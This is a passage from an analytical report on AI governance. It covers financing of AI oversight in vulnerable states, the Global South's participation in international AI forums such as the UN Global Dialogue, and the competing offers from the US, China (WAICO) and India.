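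- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel debt if the borrower spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity. This frees no money for anything else, and a country that had already stopped paying would have to find new money for the AI spending.
- **Payment by results.** The fund would release money as a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Its managers can count patients and mosquito nets, while "an AI strategy adopted" is easy to achieve on paper.

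The report also suggests pooling in-kind contributions, such as computing credits and expert advice, which companies might offer in exchange for access to new markets. But a ministry would be unwise to take purchasing advice from a company that hopes to sell to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) argues that countries need different kinds of finance for laying foundations, improving what they have, and then using it widely.

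Pledges are much larger than the proposed fund. In early 2025, a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. The United Nations report warns that several such announcements don't identify a funding source. Even if the Kigali fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing from recent initiatives.

UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that Guterres asked for the global fund again in New Delhi in February 2026. In the speech, which the United Nations published, he said the $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the largest companies, such as Amazon and Alphabet, but none of them is obliged to contribute. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres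 calls for Global AI Fund*. By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a United Nations network that will share training and expertise.

In October the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme began carrying out a separate plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that they aim to "mobilise" the money, a word that development banks often use for other investors' contributions as well as their own. There seems to be no public total of how much of the pledged money all these donors have paid so far.

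The Secretary-General's report also does not give the cost of a minimal national capacity, though it predicts that the cost will be similar across countries. If the fund were divided equally among the 92 states that the United Nations classes as vulnerable, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. The ten-person oversight unit would cost $2.4 million over ten years, less than a quarter of the lower figure.

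The length of the commitment is therefore a bigger obstacle than the amount. Most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build, according to a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, summarised in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A donor could instead promise ten years of payments that shrink each year by a tenth of the first payment, while the government's share grows. For the unit, this would cost the donor about $1.3 million, and the finance ministry would have to budget its first $24,000 in the second year.

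## Representation in international decisions

A government that pays for its own AI oversight still has little say over the foreign companies whose models it oversees. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that a few private companies make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, which safeguards to add and when to release it. No international forum makes those decisions. Forums produce principles, definitions and expectations, which have an effect only when a government turns them into law or a company chooses to follow them.

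### Who takes part in what

| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich countries | A voluntary code of conduct for AI developers |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | AI principles, and definitions that lawmakers copy |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Declarations |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Assessments of the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary |
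| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 38 founding members, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America | Training and joint projects, mostly still promises |

Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* listed only four southern members of the OECD in 2023: Mexico, Türkiye, Colombia and Costa Rica. The OECD can't compel anyone to adopt its standards, but the European Union's AI Act largely follows its definition of an AI system. A Kenyan firm that sells software in Europe therefore has to work with a definition that Kenya had no part in writing.

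The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes around the same time. Meetings followed in Seoul and Paris. In Paris, the organisers replaced "safety" in the title with "action", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

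The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A summit's host has real power over its agenda, and India used it to put access and development first. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (CADE, 2026) describes the resulting principles as voluntary.

The experts on the UN's Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity, so no government has a vote. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel can't make rules, but it can document a neglected harm, as it did with the Tigrinya mistranslation. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report in 2027.

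### Where the figure of 118 comes from

The claim that 118 countries have no part in AI governance comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisers took seven international documents and drafting processes and checked which countries had joined each one:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
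- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven international AI governance initiatives, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 were 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the Western group.

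The figure of seven is less informative than it seems, because only G7 members could join the G7 statement and so score seven out of seven. The figure of 118 also depends on the advisers' decision to exclude regional agreements, three UN texts (including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics), and membership through the European Union or the African Union. If the African Union's G20 seat, which it has held since 2023, had counted for its members, the total would have fallen to 70.

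According to slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations and the other 109 were not. The count shows that governments with little AI capacity rarely took part. Critics call this exclusion, though defenders of small groups might consider it a sensible division of labour.

The sample ends in May 2024, but people still cite the result as current. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cited it this way in October, and the UN panel did so in 2026. There seems to be no official recount, though the New Delhi Declaration allows a partial one. Its first 88 signatories were 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi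 Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That makes 89 countries.

In the original count, 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined at least one initiative and 118 had joined none. Even if all 75 also signed the New Delhi Declaration, at least 14 of its signatories must have come from the other 118. Adding the declaration to the sample would therefore leave at most 104 countries that had joined no initiative, and probably fewer, since it is unlikely that all 75 signed. Adding the Paris statement would leave at most five countries that had joined every initiative. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries attended the New Delhi summit, but this figure is unrelated to the 118 countries that had joined no initiative.

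Nearly 170 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, so only about two dozen remain outside if attendance counts as taking part. Exclusion from meetings was a serious problem in 2024 and is now a much smaller one. However, attendance figures don't measure whether anyone listened to the countries that came.

### Which arguments for inclusion have evidence

Adan wrote before the Bletchley summit that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to shape. She cites two failed agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, that a small group of mostly rich countries negotiated. These are weak examples because the decisive opposition to both came from Europe, not the countries left out. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

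The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better guide. Twenty-four countries signed it in 1987, but China and India stayed out until the treaty's members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries replace the harmful chemicals. Wider participation made the treaty work, which supports the argument for inclusion. But money seems to have mattered more to China and India than an early role in decisions.

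Another argument is that a single country with lax rules can undo everyone else's caution. Adan gives the example of software that helps design biological weapons, which may need so little computing power that many countries could already build it. The argument is plausible for such tools and for open-weight models that anyone can modify, but weaker for frontier models, because few places have the chips to train one. There seems to be no documented case of a developer moving to a poorer country to train a model that a rich one had forbidden.

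There is better evidence that companies choose where to deploy products based on local rules. In 2023 Worldcoin gave its tokens to Kenyans but not to Americans, because the legal position in the United States was uncertain. A Kenyan court eventually dealt with the company under Kenyan law, without any international agreement on AI.

The best-supported argument for southern representation is that people from the South notice harms that others miss. Kenya's reviewers found failures in Kiswahili that an English speaker could not have seen, and it took Tigrinya speakers to discover the insecticides. This evidence favours including southern clinicians, linguists and security specialists in testing. It is much weaker evidence for including diplomats, because they would not find errors such as a wrong dose in plenary meetings, even if they spoke the language.

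The case for representing the Global South in international decisions rests partly on fairness and legitimacy, which involve values that no study can settle. The factual part of the case is well supported, because AI systems affect people everywhere, whoever makes the rules. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* adds that people in the South are among the most exposed to AI's harms and have had the least influence over the rules. But including a government in decisions does not necessarily give its people a say. The Pioneer lists Myanmar among the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and that endorsement did nothing to represent the Rohingya.

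Adan also warned that exclusion would leave room for a rival coalition led by China, and in July 2026 China created one. Inclusion might not have prevented this. Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration and still became a founding member of China's organisation. A minister representing Brazil, another Bletchley signatory, attended the signing ceremony in Shanghai, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) describes Brazil as a founder too.

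### Which arguments for small groups have evidence

Small groups of countries have moved faster than the UN. Britain announced its summit in June 2023 and had a signed declaration by November. The UN set up its advisory body in October 2023 and held the first Dialogue 33 months later, after a report, a summit and a General Assembly resolution. But the small groups' results have not lasted well. Chesterman recounts that the British and American institutes had new names within two years. The American and British refusal to sign in Paris also shows that rich allies can fail to agree even when the South is not the cause.

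Defenders of small groups expect good rules to spread to other countries, and some have. Kenya based much of its Data Protection Act, the law used against Worldcoin, on the European Union's privacy law, so Kenyans benefited from rules they had no say in writing. The international tax deal, which Adan cites as another success, has done less well since the United States withdrew its support.

American and Chinese institutions produce most notable AI models, which gives strong factual support to the argument that rules need to bind only a few developers. But neither the G7 nor the OECD includes China, so the argument supports direct talks between Washington and Beijing and doesn't justify inviting Italy while leaving out Brazil. In September 2026, the two governments announced an AI dialogue, which The Business Times' *Waico* calls a pragmatic attempt to build guardrails.

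The need for secrecy is another reason to keep some groups small. Suppose a test reveals that a new model can break into a widely used hospital system, and each government that learns the details has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them. With ten governments, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent. With 170, it is 82 per cent. Some governments might also use the flaw themselves. These risks are a good reason to restrict technical details until the flaw is fixed, but they don't justify excluding most countries from decisions about who should be warned first or how quickly developers must warn them.

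The cases for narrow and broad participation conflict less than their supporters suggest. A limit on how developers train the most dangerous models needs the agreement of two governments and a handful of companies. Rules for welfare software, medical advice or elections need the participation of the countries where people use these systems, because the evidence and the authorities that would have to enforce the rules are there.

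### The Geneva Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports about 4,000 from more than 170 countries.

According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, every country can now take part in international discussions of AI governance for the first time. However, each has little time to speak. The Dialogue lasts no more than two days a year, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). If 170 states each spoke for three minutes, their speeches alone would take eight and a half hours. The advisory body had recommended two meetings a year. Digital Watch's *UN prepares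 first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that the mandate excludes military uses of AI.

The legal scholars found that the governments' statements shared a concern with access to AI and the capacity to govern it, but differed on human rights. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, so the omission was not limited to the Global South. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law.

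Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the group's statement can't represent the views of every member. More than 130 governments had to accept the text, and they probably left out whatever they disagreed on. The omission still matters because many of these governments buy surveillance systems, and giving them a larger role could produce rules that impose more requirements on foreign companies but none on the police.

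Civil society groups might have raised the subject, but they had little direct contact with governments. Five coalitions complained about this in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They also found that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented, and asked for help with visas, especially for people from the South. They wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, including mass biometric surveillance. The summary would not have been binding even if the co-chairs had agreed.

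Interest has grown since Geneva. At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. President Trump told the General Assembly that AI's risks were vastly overblown. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for shared principles and commitments on AI, but his term ends in December 2026.

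The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead the preparations, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Visas may be a bigger obstacle there than in Geneva, because the United States restricts entry from dozens of countries, many of them African. Government delegates are generally exempt, so the restrictions would mostly keep out researchers and campaigners.

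### The paradox of participation

In 2022, the researcher Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation" in AI governance. Institutions can include people from the Global South while the inequalities that inclusion was supposed to correct persist. A delegate may be able to attend and speak, for example, but have no control over priorities or funding.

Suppose Malawi sends two officials to a two-day meeting in New York. There are four discussions, and the officials can follow two at a time. The secretariat and the co-chairs have already chosen the themes. The officials propose requiring developers to test medical chatbots in national languages. Other delegates praise the idea, and the summary mentions "linguistic diversity". Malawi has formally participated in full, but no developer has to run a test, and Malawi has no money to run one itself.

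Some participants in preparatory talks for the Geneva meeting had similar concerns. They asked for more openness about how the agenda was shaped and discussed what inclusion would require beyond symbolic participation, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The South has the most control in the UN bodies, which have the least control over developers, but some of its seats there still matter. Both pairs of co-chairs have included a small developing country, giving that country some influence over the programme. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, over the objections of the United States, and without southern votes there would probably be no panel.

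### What Washington, Beijing and New Delhi offer

| | Main offer | Influence over shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Packages of American chips, models and software, with help from public lenders | None, since it rejects global governance of AI |
| China | Membership of a new organisation, training, and open-weight models | Unclear until the organisation has settled how it works |
| India | Voluntary principles, shared tools and training | Equal standing among signatories, but nothing to enforce |

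The American AI export programme began with an executive order in July 2025. It suits a government that wants good systems quickly and can pay for them. The buyer then depends on American companies and on the US government's continued permission, which foreign users of Mythos 5 lost overnight in June 2026. At the New Delhi summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told delegates that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

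China presents itself as the South's partner. Its World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the call of the Global South. No G7 or EU country was among the 29, according to The Business Times. UA.News reports in *China calls on US to join Waico organization* that China has since invited the United States to join.

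Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported. Divided equally among the members of the Group of 77, that is fewer than 40 places each, though even that could help a ministry with only one engineer.

It is too early to tell whether WAICO will give its members more control than the UN does. In August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran asked for fair and affordable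 access to computing power and AI models for all countries (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). China's response to such requests will be better evidence of members' influence than the founding speeches.

China also supports a UN-centred system, at least in principle. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends one. It argues that export controls leave less room for cooperation and make countries less willing to take part. That may be true, but China has an obvious interest in the argument because it is the main target of those controls.

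India asks the least of the countries that accept its offer. The New Delhi Declaration includes workforce development and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and resources, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's experience with many languages and tight budgets is also more relevant to Malawi than America's experience is. But India can't supply frontier models or advanced chips, and it has ties to Washington. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI.

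Countries can accept more than one of these offers. Indonesia, for example, signed both the New Delhi Declaration and the WAICO agreement. A country that can credibly turn to another supplier may get better terms from each, although incompatible systems from both would cost more to maintain.

### What middle powers can bargain with

Chesterman points out that states still have power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs. The clearest example in the Global South is India's market. India's regulator rejected Free Basics without driving Facebook away, and Indian agencies reportedly got access to Mythos. Malawi has no comparable leverage on its own.

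Minerals seem to give small economies more bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled in 2025 after it restricted exports. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries and has little role in training AI. China's restrictions on rare earths that year put more pressure on the United States, largely because China also refines most of the world's supply. A country that mines minerals but doesn't refine them has a weaker position. It may also have more urgent things to bargain for. In December 2025 the Congolese government signed a minerals partnership with the United States while seeking American help to end the war in its east.

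The Group of 77 has about two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, enough to create a panel, appoint its members or add a subject to the agenda. It can't use those votes to make a company disclose a test result, because the Assembly's resolutions don't bind companies.

Joint procurement might give governments more influence over AI suppliers than UN declarations do. If ten African governments each bought an AI assistant for 50,000 civil servants at $10 per person a month, together they would spend $60 million a year. They could require the supplier to test the assistant in ten languages, report failures and give six months' notice before withdrawing a version. The tests would cost the supplier a tiny part of that sum, and the governments could withhold payment if it didn't run them, a power that no UN declaration gives them.

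African governments have bought jointly before. In 2021, the African Union arranged to buy up to 400 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Most of the doses arrived long after rich countries had received theirs, so a large joint order did not secure early delivery. Software is easier to supply, because serving one more customer doesn't leave less for others. Getting ten finance ministries to agree on one contract and pay for it on time would be harder.
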